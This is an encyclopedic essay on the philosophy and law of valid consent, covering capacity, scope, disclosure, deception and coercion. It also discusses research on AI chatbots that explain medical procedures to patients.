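# Valid Consent under Manipulation, Delegation and AI Intermediaries

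## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is the act by which a person permits someone else to do what would otherwise wrong that person. A physician who examines a man's testicles for cancer does nothing wrong if the man has agreed to the examination but commits a battery if he has not, even though the touch, the motive and the medical benefit may be the same. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power magic in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, by the tort scholar Kenneth Simons, starts from Hurd's line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party".

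The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the general form of consent: A consents to B's doing something to A, under a certain description of what B does. The description matters as much as who A and B are. If a man agrees to a cancer examination, a physician who touches him in the same way for some other purpose does so without his consent.

Consent changes the rights and duties between people. A has a right that B not touch A, take A's car or enter A's home, and B has a matching duty. Consent releases B from that duty but not from B's other duties. Massimo Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a man who borrows a friend's car to catch a flight. With the friend's consent, taking the car does not violate the friend's right to it, but it may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family needs the car.

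### Tokens, valid consent and wise choices

A nurse asks a patient whether he may draw her blood. She mishears, thinks he has asked whether she is comfortable, and says yes. In this example from DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, the patient has given a token of consent, which is an outward sign such as a word, a signature or a click. A token usually accompanies valid consent, which is consent that makes the act permissible, but here it does not.

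A token of consent, such as a signed form, can have clear content and still permit nothing. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, imagines someone who signs, under threat of death, a form saying that B may take their prized motorbike. The form refers only to the motorbike, yet B may not take it. Manson compares it to a forged theatre ticket, which is clearly for a particular musical but is still void. A signature has no more force than a nod that both sides understand, although a form leaves a record.

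The validity of consent also doesn't depend on whether the choice serves the person's interests. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, someone who has a lip pierced and regrets it has still given valid consent. A patient whose doctor deceives him into a treatment has not, even if that treatment is best for him. People can consent to things they don't like. Simons describes a host who invites a bore to dinner out of obligation, hoping he will decline. The guest comes, but he is not trespassing, because the host consented to his visit.

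### A state of mind or a message?

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. Renzo's test case is a father who watches through a security camera as his estranged son reaches for money in the father's car. The father cannot contact his son but does not want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. The question is whether the son has still stolen it.

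On the mental-state view, the son has not stolen from his father. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection, and that words and gestures are evidence of it. On the behavioural view, consent requires some outward expression, and many versions require communicating it to the other person. The son has stolen on this view, because his father has expressed nothing.

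Readers' intuitions about such cases do not settle much. Tom Dougherty (2019), who defends the behavioural view, notes in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about the same examples. Both camps have therefore looked for analogies. Dougherty compares consent to making a promise. A promise turns a permission into a duty and consent does the reverse, so he argues that since a promise has to be communicated to someone, consent should be too. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept this about promises but deny that it applies to consent. Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan instead compare consent to abandoning property, which they think an owner can do by will alone. Dougherty replies that abandonment also requires behaviour.

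Renzo objects that each analogy assumes its conclusion, and this seems right. Someone who has not already decided whether consent needs communication has little reason to model it on promising rather than on abandonment. Renzo asks instead what the power to consent is for. It lets people control whether others wrong them, which favours the mental view, because if consent took effect only once the other person understood the message, a spam filter could defeat it. But the power also gives the other person a fair chance to avoid becoming a wrongdoer, and the son in the car has made no use of that chance. Renzo concludes that the father's consent is real but "defective". The son has not committed the wrong of taking money without consent, but he still owes something, perhaps an apology. *Consent as an act of commitment* (Robert Goodin, 2024) combines the two elements differently, as an inner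 act followed by an outer one.

American tort law formally leans towards the mental view. Simons cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, which defines consent as willingness in fact and adds that it need not be communicated. Simons found no case that discusses this second point. Courts rarely have to choose between the views, because willingness is hard to prove without a sign of it, and because a separate doctrine, apparent consent, protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the other person consents. A newer paper by Simons (abstract reproduced in LexBlog, 2026) treats presumed or hypothetical consent as a third category. In such cases, the actor knows that the other person has not consented, for instance because she is unconscious, but has no reason to think that she would have refused if asked.

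### The conditions of validity

According to Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, philosophers widely agree on five conditions for valid consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and a token. Disclosure and understanding both concern information, which leaves four things that can go wrong:

- Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and make the decision in question. A toddler may own toys but cannot give them away.
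- Information covers what the other side must reveal and what the person must grasp. An osteopath who twists a patient's neck further than she knows to be safe, and keeps quiet about the danger, acts without valid consent.
- Voluntariness is freedom from coercion and other controlling influence. A woman who agrees to an operation because she fears what her husband will do if she refuses has not consented voluntarily.
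- The token has to be a deliberate sign of consent. A patient who signs a consent form in the belief that it is a petition has authorised nothing.

Capacity comes first because it determines who has the power to consent. DeGrazia and Millum favour treating capacity as relative to the decision, since a person may be able to choose today's clothes but not to assess a clinical trial. A widely accepted test in American medicine assesses four abilities: to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate one's own situation and what each option would mean for it, and reason about the options.

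Bromwich and Millum argue that the four-abilities test is too strict. Their invented patient Medhi, who has moderate dementia, has given blood for years and knows that it involves a needle in his arm and that the blood goes to other patients. When the donation centre starts to offer plasma donation as well, he cannot remember the difference long enough to compare the two, so by this test he can no longer consent even to giving blood. A looser test, which requires only that a person can still value things, lets him give blood, but it also seems to let him enrol in a risky early-stage drug trial that he wrongly believes will cure his leukaemia.

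Their solution splits capacity in two. The ability to value things gives a person the power to consent. The claim that others not overrule her decisions for her own good requires the more demanding ability to be responsible for those decisions. Someone with dementia might then keep the power to consent while her carers keep a duty to check whether the arrangement is good for her. This handles the hard cases better than either single test, but the drawback is that valid consent no longer settles whether other people may step in.

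### Scope and revocation

The scope of consent is the set of acts it covers. Letting B into a house does not let C in, and agreeing to surgery on an ear does not permit surgery on a foot. In DeGrazia and Millum's example, patients give blood samples on a form that clearly restricts their use to diabetes research. A researcher who uses the samples ten years later to study mood disorders has gone outside the scope of the patients' consent.

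It is hard to say what determines the scope of a person's consent. In Manson's example, a man asks a woman for a kiss, she eagerly says yes, and he runs out of the room. May he kiss her when he comes back from a bicycle ride, or after twenty years? Her intention plainly matters, but intention alone cannot determine the scope, because a patient who agrees to a blood test also permits one with a syringe made in Scotland, though she never considered where it was made. Asking what she would have refused had she known does not settle the scope either, since people often regret valid consent.

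Dougherty's book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, ties the boundary to evidence. Jonathan Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the principle. An act by Y falls within the scope of X's consent at a given time if and only if

1. X consents at that time, or has consented earlier and not revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence that Y has at that time sufficiently supports the reading that X means the consent to cover this act;
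3. the evidence that Y would have after making proper checks sufficiently supports that reading too.

Ichikawa objects to Dougherty's principle with an example. Someone asks to use a back yard while the owner is away, hoping to meet a few friends there. The owner nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words, and the owner hurries off. On Dougherty's principle, the consent does not cover the gathering because the evidence is too thin. Ichikawa thinks the consent does cover it, but that the borrower has a separate duty to check before acting on it. Both agree that a careful borrower would ask again. If the borrower goes ahead without asking, Dougherty's principle implies that this violates the owner's rights, while Ichikawa thinks it is reckless about those rights but does not violate them.

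To revoke consent is to withdraw it after giving it, and how freely a person can do so depends on the domain. The seller of a car cannot take back a signed contract, but a patient can withdraw consent to an invasive procedure, and a medical team that continues anyway acts without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that consent in medicine may serve to give patients ongoing control as well as to provide a single authorisation. Dougherty and Ichikawa both hold that consent can be revoked even if the other person does not understand the revocation, which would mean that someone can lose permission without knowing it.

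### Why require consent at all

The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects people, who usually know their own good better than a doctor does and care about it more. But protection may not be the only reason, since most people believe that a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a life-saving transfusion even when everyone around the patient thinks it would be best.

Autonomy has been the dominant rationale for requiring consent since the 1970s. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that an autonomous person acts freely on a self-chosen plan, and that consent requirements respect this autonomy. But this account has difficulty with a surgeon who tries out an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without her consent, which wrongs her gravely even though it interrupts nothing she was doing. Self-ownership explains that case more easily, because the patient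 owns her body and even a harmless touch requires her permission. It has trouble accounting for the duty to inform, since property rights seldom oblige anyone to explain risks to an owner.

Other writers see consent as a barrier against abuse, meaning assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. This view doesn't explain why a doctor who has already given an honest and clear explanation should try again on noticing that the patient still misunderstands. Another rationale is non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. It explains well why people have the right to leave a medical trial at any point, but explains less clearly why doctors need consent even when they are supervised too closely to mistreat anyone with impunity.

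These reasons often support the same conclusion, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a competent adult who refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability. He refuses because he has simply misunderstood the medical facts, and there is no time to correct him. Protecting him is a reason to operate. Autonomy, if it means informed self-government, gives no clear reason not to, because an uninformed refusal is not an autonomous decision, and some philosophers have defended forced care in roughly similar cases. Self-ownership rules out the operation, since owners may refuse for bad reasons. Non-domination is a reason against letting a surgeon overrule patients at will, and strapping the man to a bed looks like the kind of assault that the abuse rationale is meant to prevent.

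In medical practice, an uninformed patient's refusal still stands. The philosopher David Enoch's notion of autonomy as sovereignty, which gives a person the final say even when uninformed, would support this practice, but it cannot then explain why some matters fall under a person's sovereignty and others do not. A refusal can bind other people even when the person refusing could not have given valid consent. The conditions listed above are therefore tests for permission, and a refusal has to meet far fewer of them.

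### Where an intermediary can enter

Most of these examples involve two people dealing with each other directly, but consent can also involve an intermediary. An intermediary can request consent for someone else, as a nurse does when seeking a patient's agreement for a surgeon. It can carry the request and the answer, as a form, a website or a messenger does. Or it can answer for the person whose rights are at stake, as a parent does for a small child. An AI agent, software that takes actions for a user, can fill any of these roles.

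A messenger who misreports a decision can leave the recipient wrong about whether they have consent. In a case that Alexander, Hurd and Westen put to Dougherty, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he is not welcome, but Jim comes anyway. For Alexander and colleagues, Jane's willingness is enough to make Jim a guest. Dougherty answers that Jane's instruction to Ken was already public behaviour expressing her decision, so Jim can also be a guest on the behavioural view. Jim therefore has permission that he believes he lacks. With a different lie, Ken could have made him believe in an invitation that Jane never gave.

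## Being informed: disclosure, understanding and deception

Most modern work on informed consent starts from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, a 1986 book by the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. They describe informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she authorises a proposal, rather than merely going along with it, and does so intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control. On this account, a false belief about an operation can invalidate consent to it, because someone who acts on a false belief is to that extent not acting autonomously.

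Research ethics made this idea more demanding. Most regulations require researchers to disclose a study's purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, and the participant's freedom to withdraw. The "standard view", as Bromwich and Millum call it in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2013), adds that consent is valid only if the participant understands all of this. Faden and Beauchamp themselves treat disclosure mainly as a means to understanding. Dougherty points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) that their account allows a patient who is already a medical expert to give valid consent without hearing anything from the doctor.

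### How much to disclose

Nobody can disclose everything, so the law needs a rule for choosing what to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives three legal standards:

- The professional standard covers whatever doctors in the field customarily mention.
- The reasonable person standard covers whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent.
- The individual standard covers whatever this patient would find pertinent given her own values, including unusual ones, so long as she is otherwise reasonable.

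Suppose a singer needs a neck operation with a small risk of leaving her slightly hoarse, and surgeons don't customarily mention such a minor complication. Under the professional standard, her surgeon doesn't have to tell her about it. Under the reasonable person standard, the surgeon may well be free to leave it out, depending on how much a typical patient would care about slight hoarseness. Under the individual standard, the surgeon has to tell her because hoarseness could end her career. That standard also gives the surgeon a reason to ask what she does for a living.

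British law has moved from the professional standard to something close to the individual one. Under the older *Bolam* test, doctors' professional judgement determined what patients were told. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) explains that since the *Montgomery* ruling, doctors have had to talk with patients to find out which risks matter to them.

### What patients and participants take in

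Disclosure often fails to produce understanding. Bromwich and Millum cite surveys from around the world in which apparently competent trial participants did not understand key parts of what researchers had told them. Many participants mistake research procedures for treatment chosen for their benefit, an error bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Others do not realise that in a placebo-controlled trial they may never receive the drug. Hard-to-read consent forms make this worse. A 2003 study by Paasche-Orlow and colleagues put the standard consent wording of American medical schools at a tenth-grade reading level, while about half of American adults read at an eighth-grade level or below.

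This creates a dilemma. If valid consent requires people to understand everything that researchers ought to disclose, then many participants never gave it, and many trials that looked ethical were not. Insisting on the requirement could also end useful research and treatment, because there may be no feasible reform that gets everyone to understand. Alternatively, the requirement may be too strict.

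### Disclosure as a protection against control

Bromwich and Millum think it is too strict, and they compare two researchers studying a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. The open researcher knows only about A and B, discloses both, and adds that there may be unknown risks. The secretive researcher also knows about C, but discloses only A and B and gives the same warning. Both participants understand what they hear and agree to take the drug, but only the consent given to the open researcher seems valid. Yet both participants are competent, nobody has threatened them, and they know the same facts. The only difference is that the secretive researcher withheld a risk she knew about.

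Bromwich and Millum explain the difference by control. Competent adults have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, and a researcher who selects which facts a person gets to weigh takes over part of that decision. Hiding risk C therefore makes the choice less voluntary, much as a threat would. They call this fraudulent disclosure. It occurs when

1. a researcher asks a participant to use a right of his to permit something otherwise impermissible, and
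2. in describing it, the researcher voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact that she knows and has reason to think is in his "inducement set".

The philosopher Joel Feinberg uses the term "inducement set" for the truths that would incline a person towards or against a decision if he believed them.

Neither condition depends on bad intentions, which matters for Bromwich and Millum's main historical case. In 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The physician who sought most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance. He said that a lump would form and then disappear over a few weeks, but he did not mention cancer or tell the patients that the procedure was experimental. The researchers thought it was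 medically irrelevant that the cells were cancerous, and they wanted to spare the patients needless anxiety. Bromwich and Millum think this worry counts against the researchers, because if the word "cancer" might have led patients to refuse, the researchers had good reason to disclose that the cells were cancerous.

On this account, a researcher owes a participant a fair opportunity to understand the study, and she can meet that duty even if he ends up ignorant. Dawn, a hypothetical asthma patient, wants to join a study for the free check-up and up to $260. She gives up on a readable consent form after two minutes and tells the investigator that it all seems straightforward. Her consent may still be valid, though she may have chosen badly. A researcher who explains a study in jargon, or in English to someone who speaks only Spanish, has not given a fair opportunity. Neither has a doctor who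 learns how common the therapeutic misconception is but keeps explaining trials the same way.

Bromwich and Millum also argue that the standard view is beyond repair. If valid consent required knowing every fact relevant to the decision, nobody could consent to an experimental drug, because researchers run the trial to discover some of those facts. A defender could limit the requirement to relevant facts that the researcher already knows, but it is hard to see how the researcher's knowledge could affect whether a participant knows what he is agreeing to, since that depends on the participant's own state of mind.

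Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that for consent to be valid, a person must know that he is giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. The last requirement means that he and the other person must share an understanding of how the rights between them will change. If a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood and he thinks she wants to sketch it, his agreement does not permit her to use a needle. But a patient who pictures a fine needle and gets a thick biopsy needle may have consented to it if he and the doctor both took "needle" to mean any medical needle.

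### Explaining again, and what no explanation can replace

Dougherty agrees that people can give valid consent without understanding everything they should have been told, but he doubts that control explains the duty to disclose. A researcher who stops handing out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them has failed in her duty, but she is hardly controlling anyone or committing fraud. He compares her to a professor who writes a sloppy course description. Students can complain that this negligence influenced their choices, even though the professor was not trying to steer them.

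Dougherty bases the duty to disclose on a duty to help people choose, and borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian takes a short cut across the site and gets hurt. The officials can cite the pedestrian's choice in their defence only if they publicised the danger. Dougherty generalises that if someone neglects a duty to help a person decide, and that neglect explains the decision, they cannot use the decision to justify interfering with the person's body or property. The duty requires only what we can reasonably expect of people. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have disclosed dangers that nobody had discovered, but a researcher who gave one in 2000 without disclosing them would not have that excuse.

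This gives a natural account of why a doctor should explain again when a patient has misunderstood an honest and clear explanation. What counts as reasonable help depends on what the helper can see. An information sheet may be enough for most participants in a low-risk psychology study, but if one of them says she does not understand it, reasonable help may include talking her through it. Bromwich and Millum could reply that a researcher who knows that a participant has not understood, and carries on anyway, is no longer giving her a fair opportunity. That seems right, but it is a strain to call an honest doctor's failure to explain again a kind of fraud.

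The duty to explain has limits. People who choose not to read what they receive take responsibility for their ignorance. Dougherty argues that someone who tries and fails to understand a side effect can still accept it if they know roughly how likely and how bad it is.

Ignorance can invalidate consent even when nobody is at fault. In Dougherty's example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis. She can wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses and kills him first. Or she can prop up the structure, which would crush his foot. They share no language, so she gestures to ask if she may move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has done all she can, and he knows she is about to move him. His consent looks valid by Millum and Bromwich's three conditions. Dougherty thinks it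 is invalid because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, so the medic has to act in his best interests, as she would if he were unconscious.

If Dougherty is right, valid consent requires a grasp of the major risks, the major benefits and the alternatives, however hard the other party has tried to explain them. A case from Millum and Bromwich's paper shows the disagreement. Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, joins an early vaccine trial after his oncologist has carefully talked him through it. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. He is surprised that there are any, since she is a doctor. His consent can be valid on Millum and Bromwich's view, but on Dougherty's he seems to have understood too little, and he did not choose to be ignorant. The oncologist may have done nothing wrong so far, but now that she knows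 he misunderstood, she should explain the trial again before giving the second injection.

Dougherty's view fits Miguel's case better, because it is hard to believe Miguel accepted a risk he had never registered. But Bromwich and Millum's comparison still shows that it matters what a researcher knows and hides, and a theory based only on the participant's understanding cannot explain why. The surveys of trial participants therefore do not show by themselves that the consent was invalid. A participant who has forgotten who funded the study is in a very different position from one who doesn't realise the drug could seriously harm him.

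### Which lies invalidate consent

A man with high blood pressure tells his doctor that he will not take any drug with sexual side effects. She thinks he badly needs treatment, so she prescribes a drug that commonly causes erectile dysfunction and tells him that it does not. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (Taylor 2024) uses this example. The man's consent is invalid on every view described so far, but there is disagreement about how far this result extends.

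A patient's consent to a procedure can be invalid because he was not told about a consequence, even if he knows what the procedure is. In a case that Dougherty bases loosely on a 1958 Minnesota lawsuit, a physician removes a patient's prostate without disclosing that this will make him sterile. The patient knows what the physician will remove, but the physician still wrongs him by operating. The view, familiar from criminal law, that a lie invalidates consent only if it concerns the nature of the act itself is therefore too narrow for medicine.

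Dougherty defended a much broader view in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He argued that deceiving someone about a deal-breaker, a fact that would have changed their decision, invalidates their consent to sex, even if other people would find the fact trivial. One challenge to this view concerns innocent mistakes. Suppose Candace asks Courtney to store a pair of antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Candace knows that Courtney refuses on principle to store dictators' property, but keeps quiet about where the skis came from, and Courtney agrees. If Courtney's ignorance defeats her consent in this case, it seems to defeat it when Candace doesn't know about the skis' origin either, because Courtney's state of mind is the same. Dougherty answers that an innocent Candace is blameless, but that her innocence does not make Courtney's consent valid.

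Taylor instead concludes from such cases that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without reducing her autonomy, because it does not make her choice any less her own. If he is right, autonomous authorisation is the wrong reason for requiring doctors to inform patients, even though the requirement is sound.

The broad view has trouble with ordinary ignorance. In an example from Millum and Bromwich, Miguel joins a trial without knowing that its lead investigator has a beard. Beards make him extremely anxious, and he would have refused had he known. The oncologist has no idea that this could matter to him. Millum and Bromwich find his consent clearly valid, and if it were not, nobody could safely rely on anyone's agreement. In a similar case from Dougherty's own 2020 paper, a host invites an acquaintance to dinner, unaware that the guest belongs to an organisation whose members he would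 never have invited. Dougherty says that the guest is not trespassing, which is difficult to square with the claim that ignorance of any deal-breaker defeats consent.

The control account handles these cases better because it makes the validity of consent depend on where the ignorance came from. Miguel's oncologist could control his decision by lying about the beard, but only if she knew that he cares about beards. But control comes in degrees, and Bromwich and Millum leave open how much of it invalidates consent. If a researcher lies to hide a risk that the participant has already read about elsewhere, she disrespects him but doesn't control his decision, so his consent is still valid. The most defensible position is therefore between the narrow and the broad view. A lie normally invalidates consent if it changed the decision and the liar had reason to expect that it might.

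People may sometimes withhold even a decisive fact, as long as they do so openly. In another of Bromwich and Millum's examples, a man who has vowed never to support the projects of adulterers asks a researcher whether she or her colleague has ever been unfaithful. She may refuse to answer about herself, and she should refuse to answer about her colleague. But she must tell him that she is refusing, so that he can decide whether to take part without the answer.

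This kind of openness also offers a way to run psychology experiments that depend on deception. The bioethicist David Wendler has defended a compromise called authorised deception. Researchers tell people in advance that the study will mislead them about something, without saying what, and anyone who objects can decline. On Dougherty's view, however, people have to know about major risks before they can accept them, so a general warning could not excuse researchers who hide a serious danger.

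Doctors face a harder version of this problem with the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most philosophers who discuss the effect would let a doctor withhold some information when it is severe and otherwise unavoidable. Prominent bioethicists condemn the deceptive use of placebos, although this is also meant to help the patient.

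### AI systems that explain a procedure

Hospitals in Britain and elsewhere commonly have a junior doctor, rather than the operating surgeon, explain an operation to the patient. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Consent-GPT*, consider giving this task to a chatbot built on a large language model. In their scenario, Jane has already decided with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied, a permanent form of contraception. In the weeks before the operation, she can question the chatbot through an app whenever she likes. The transcript goes into her medical records, and on the day of the operation her doctor briefly goes over the information with her and confirms her consent.

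Allen and colleagues argue that if junior doctors may obtain consent, a well-tested chatbot probably could too. Their case rests on how badly hospitals obtain consent now. In a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 57% had never heard a senior colleague formally explain the procedure, and 73% had never sought consent under supervision. The argument does not apply where the law forbids any delegation. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a neurosurgeon who had left part of the explanation to an assistant had not obtained valid consent.

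There is still little direct evidence that chatbots improve patients' understanding. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies, of which 28 assessed the answers or documents that AI systems produced. They describe the results of three randomised trials with patients:

- Aydin and colleagues let patients question GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. These patients understood the risks significantly better than patients whom a physician had informed, and were about equally satisfied.
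- Chung and colleagues had men use GPT-4 before vasectomy counselling. Clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, against 6.7 for men who had only the usual consultation, and the consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.
- Gan and colleagues used ChatGPT with patients awaiting knee replacement. Afterwards these patients scored 10.5 on an anxiety scale, against 12.8 for the comparison group, and were more satisfied with the preparation.

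Only the angiography trial measured what patients understood. The vasectomy trial recorded clinicians' impressions, and a calm, satisfied patient may still have missed the main risk. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all three trials, since patients know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Patients' own reports have a similar weakness. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) reports that more than 80% of people who read GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials said they understood better, but the model made errors when it went beyond the source text.

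Agreement is an even worse sign of understanding. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people took a quiz on a privacy policy. Among those who were free to consent whatever their score, 96.9% of those who passed consented, as did 97.3% of those who failed. This result gives a reason to build questions into a consent chatbot, as Allen and colleagues suggest, to stop patients from clicking through.

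Accuracy varies between systems. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* (2026), ten anaesthesiologists rated three chatbots' answers to 30 questions about sedation on a five-point scale. Gemini averaged 4.73, Copilot 4.01 and ChatGPT 2.89. In one study included in Dababneh and colleagues' review, ChatGPT made up 37% of its references. That review covers only work found by February 2025, so the models tested are several generations old and their error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

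Simplifying a consent form can also remove important information. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of consent forms at 15 academic medical centres from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. But in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a model made Korean consent forms for liver surgery easier to read, and reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. An empathetic tone can also mislead patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) notes that replies rated as more empathetic were sometimes also further from the scientific consensus and more likely to cause harm.

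The public is somewhat wary of AI explainers. In a 2025 experiment, Allen and colleagues showed 376 British adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and varied only who had supposedly conducted it and in what setting. About 88% agreed that the consent was valid when the explainer was an AI, compared with 96% for a junior doctor and 98% for the surgeon. Satisfaction differed much more, at about 60% for the AI and 97% for the surgeon. Yet participants in the AI group were told that the patient had two weeks to ask questions, and the other groups were told of a ten-minute talk on the morning of surgery. On any of the accounts above, the extra time should count in the AI's favour, so the lower ratings probably reflect distrust of the AI or the lack of human contact.

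A chatbot can reasonably do much of the disclosure. It can explain the usual risks and alternatives in plain words, translate them, and answer the same question repeatedly. It can also ask the patient what she cares about, which the individual standard requires someone to do. Chatbots may also raise the standard of disclosure that patients can expect. On Dougherty's account, a doctor's limited time can be one limit on the duty to explain, but this excuse becomes weaker once a further explanation takes almost no effort.

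Allen and colleagues say the clinician must also judge whether the patient has capacity and is choosing voluntarily, and make sure that the information meets the legal standard. In their simulated conversation, Jane says that the operation sounds invasive and that she is not sure about it, but that she doesn't want to upset her partner. The chatbot sensibly replies that the decision should be about her, and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps a counsellor. Someone still has to find out whether she is agreeing under pressure, and a surgeon who does not read the transcript will not know to ask. Under guidance from Britain's General Medical Council, junior doctors should refer questions that are beyond them to a senior colleague. Allen and colleagues doubt that a language model can judge its own limits in the same way.

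The surgeon also remains responsible for disclosing the risks she knows about. If the chatbot leaves out one of these risks and she operates without mentioning it, she is in the same position as the researcher who kept quiet about risk C. The case is less clear if the chatbot generates a reassuring falsehood and she does not notice. Bromwich and Millum's account suggests that the consent may still be valid, because she has not used the falsehood to control the decision. On Dougherty's account, validity depends on whether she neglected a reasonable check and whether the patient still understood the major risks. With a full transcript in the patient's records, such a check is easy, so a surgeon who skips it has less of an excuse than one who never heard what a junior doctor told the patient.

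## Being free: coercion, manipulation and nudges

Jane, who worried about upsetting her partner, could fully understand her operation and still not agree to it freely. Coercion is the most obvious way to lose that freedom. The motorbike owner, for example, signed a form under threat of death.

### Threats, offers and bad alternatives

Coercion is a threat to make someone worse off unless they comply. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, start from a widely accepted analysis by Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller. On this analysis, A coerces B in a way that invalidates B's consent only if

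1. A proposes to violate B's rights, or to break an obligation to B, if B refuses; and
2. refusing is not a reasonable option for B.

A threat to pour someone's tea down the sink fails the second condition, because people can put up with losing a cup of tea. A surgeon's warning that a patient with appendicitis will probably die without an operation fails the first, because she isn't threatening to violate his rights, even though he has as little choice as the motorbike's owner. His consent can be valid even if she charges for the operation, as long as he has no right to get it free.

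Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what "worse off" is measured against. In *Payment in challenge studies*, Wertheimer's test compares the proposal with how the person would otherwise fare. Millum and Garnett compare it with what the person is morally entitled to. Suppose a hospital owes poor patients free care but usually turns them away, and then offers to treat one of them if he joins a trial. Under Wertheimer's test this is an offer, because the patient would probably go untreated otherwise, but under Millum and Garnett's it is a threat to withhold care he is owed. Millum and Garnett's test gives the better answer here, since a hospital shouldn't be able to turn a threat into an offer by routinely neglecting its patients.

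Blackmail is a problem for the moral comparison, though. An adulterer has no right to have other people keep his affair secret, so a blackmailer who threatens to reveal it doesn't threaten to violate his rights. Yet the adulterer hardly seems to pay freely. Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, accept that this is a general problem for the rights-based analysis and leave open how to solve it.

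Offers are a harder case than threats. In Millum and Garnett's main example, a drug company wants to test a blood pressure drug in a part of sub-Saharan Africa where most people live on less than a dollar a day. It offers participants about $100, enough to feed hungry children or pay off a household's debts. The chair of the research ethics committee thinks such a sum would be coercive, so the committee will approve the study only if the company pays far less.

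Many people who run or review research would agree with the chair. In an American survey by Emily Largent and colleagues, 65% said that people are coerced if they join a study only for the money, and 82% said so if those people feel they have no reasonable alternative. But if doing something only for the money means being coerced, almost every employer coerces its staff.

On the rights-based analysis, the $100 is not coercive. The villagers have no right to this money from the researchers, so the researchers violate nobody's rights by paying only those who take part. This holds even if someone else, such as the villagers' government, wrongs them by leaving them poor. It might not hold for researchers who work for that government.

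Millum and Garnett think that the chair has still noticed something bad, which they call coercion as subjection. B is subject to A's will in this sense when

1. B does something because it is the only way to avoid an outcome that B finds unacceptable;
2. A has got B to do it by helping to make it the only way out; and
3. A acts at least partly on reasons that do not also move B.

An offer can meet the second condition, because nobody could escape poverty by joining the trial until the researchers offered to pay. The villagers want money and the researchers want data, so the trial probably meets all three. A study that pays American students $5,000 to stay in hospital and catch influenza probably doesn't meet all three, since most students could live with more debt or a dull job. Patients with a fatal nerve disease may have no good alternative to a drug trial, but those who join to help future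 sufferers share the researchers' main aim.

Subjection is bad for people, but on this account it doesn't invalidate their consent. Millum and Garnett describe uninsured patients with HIV who join a study to get drugs they can't get elsewhere. The researchers want the patients' samples for work on immune disorders, which the patients may not care about at all. Without the drugs, the patients will probably die. It would be strange to conclude that they haven't consented, or that the researchers should call off the study. The philosopher Alex London objects that valid consent has to be autonomous and that subjection compromises autonomy. Millum and Garnett reply that almost every decision falls short of perfect autonomy, so a theory of consent has to specify which shortcomings matter.

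If Millum and Garnett are right, cutting the payment makes things worse. The researchers' control over a villager depends on how bad her alternatives are, and a lower payment doesn't improve them. Someone desperate enough to do dangerous work for a dollar is no less under her employer's control than someone who would hold out for $100, and she gets less for it. Money could still invalidate consent if it stopped someone from thinking clearly, but that would be a loss of capacity. Millum and Garnett know of no evidence that payment makes people decide worse.

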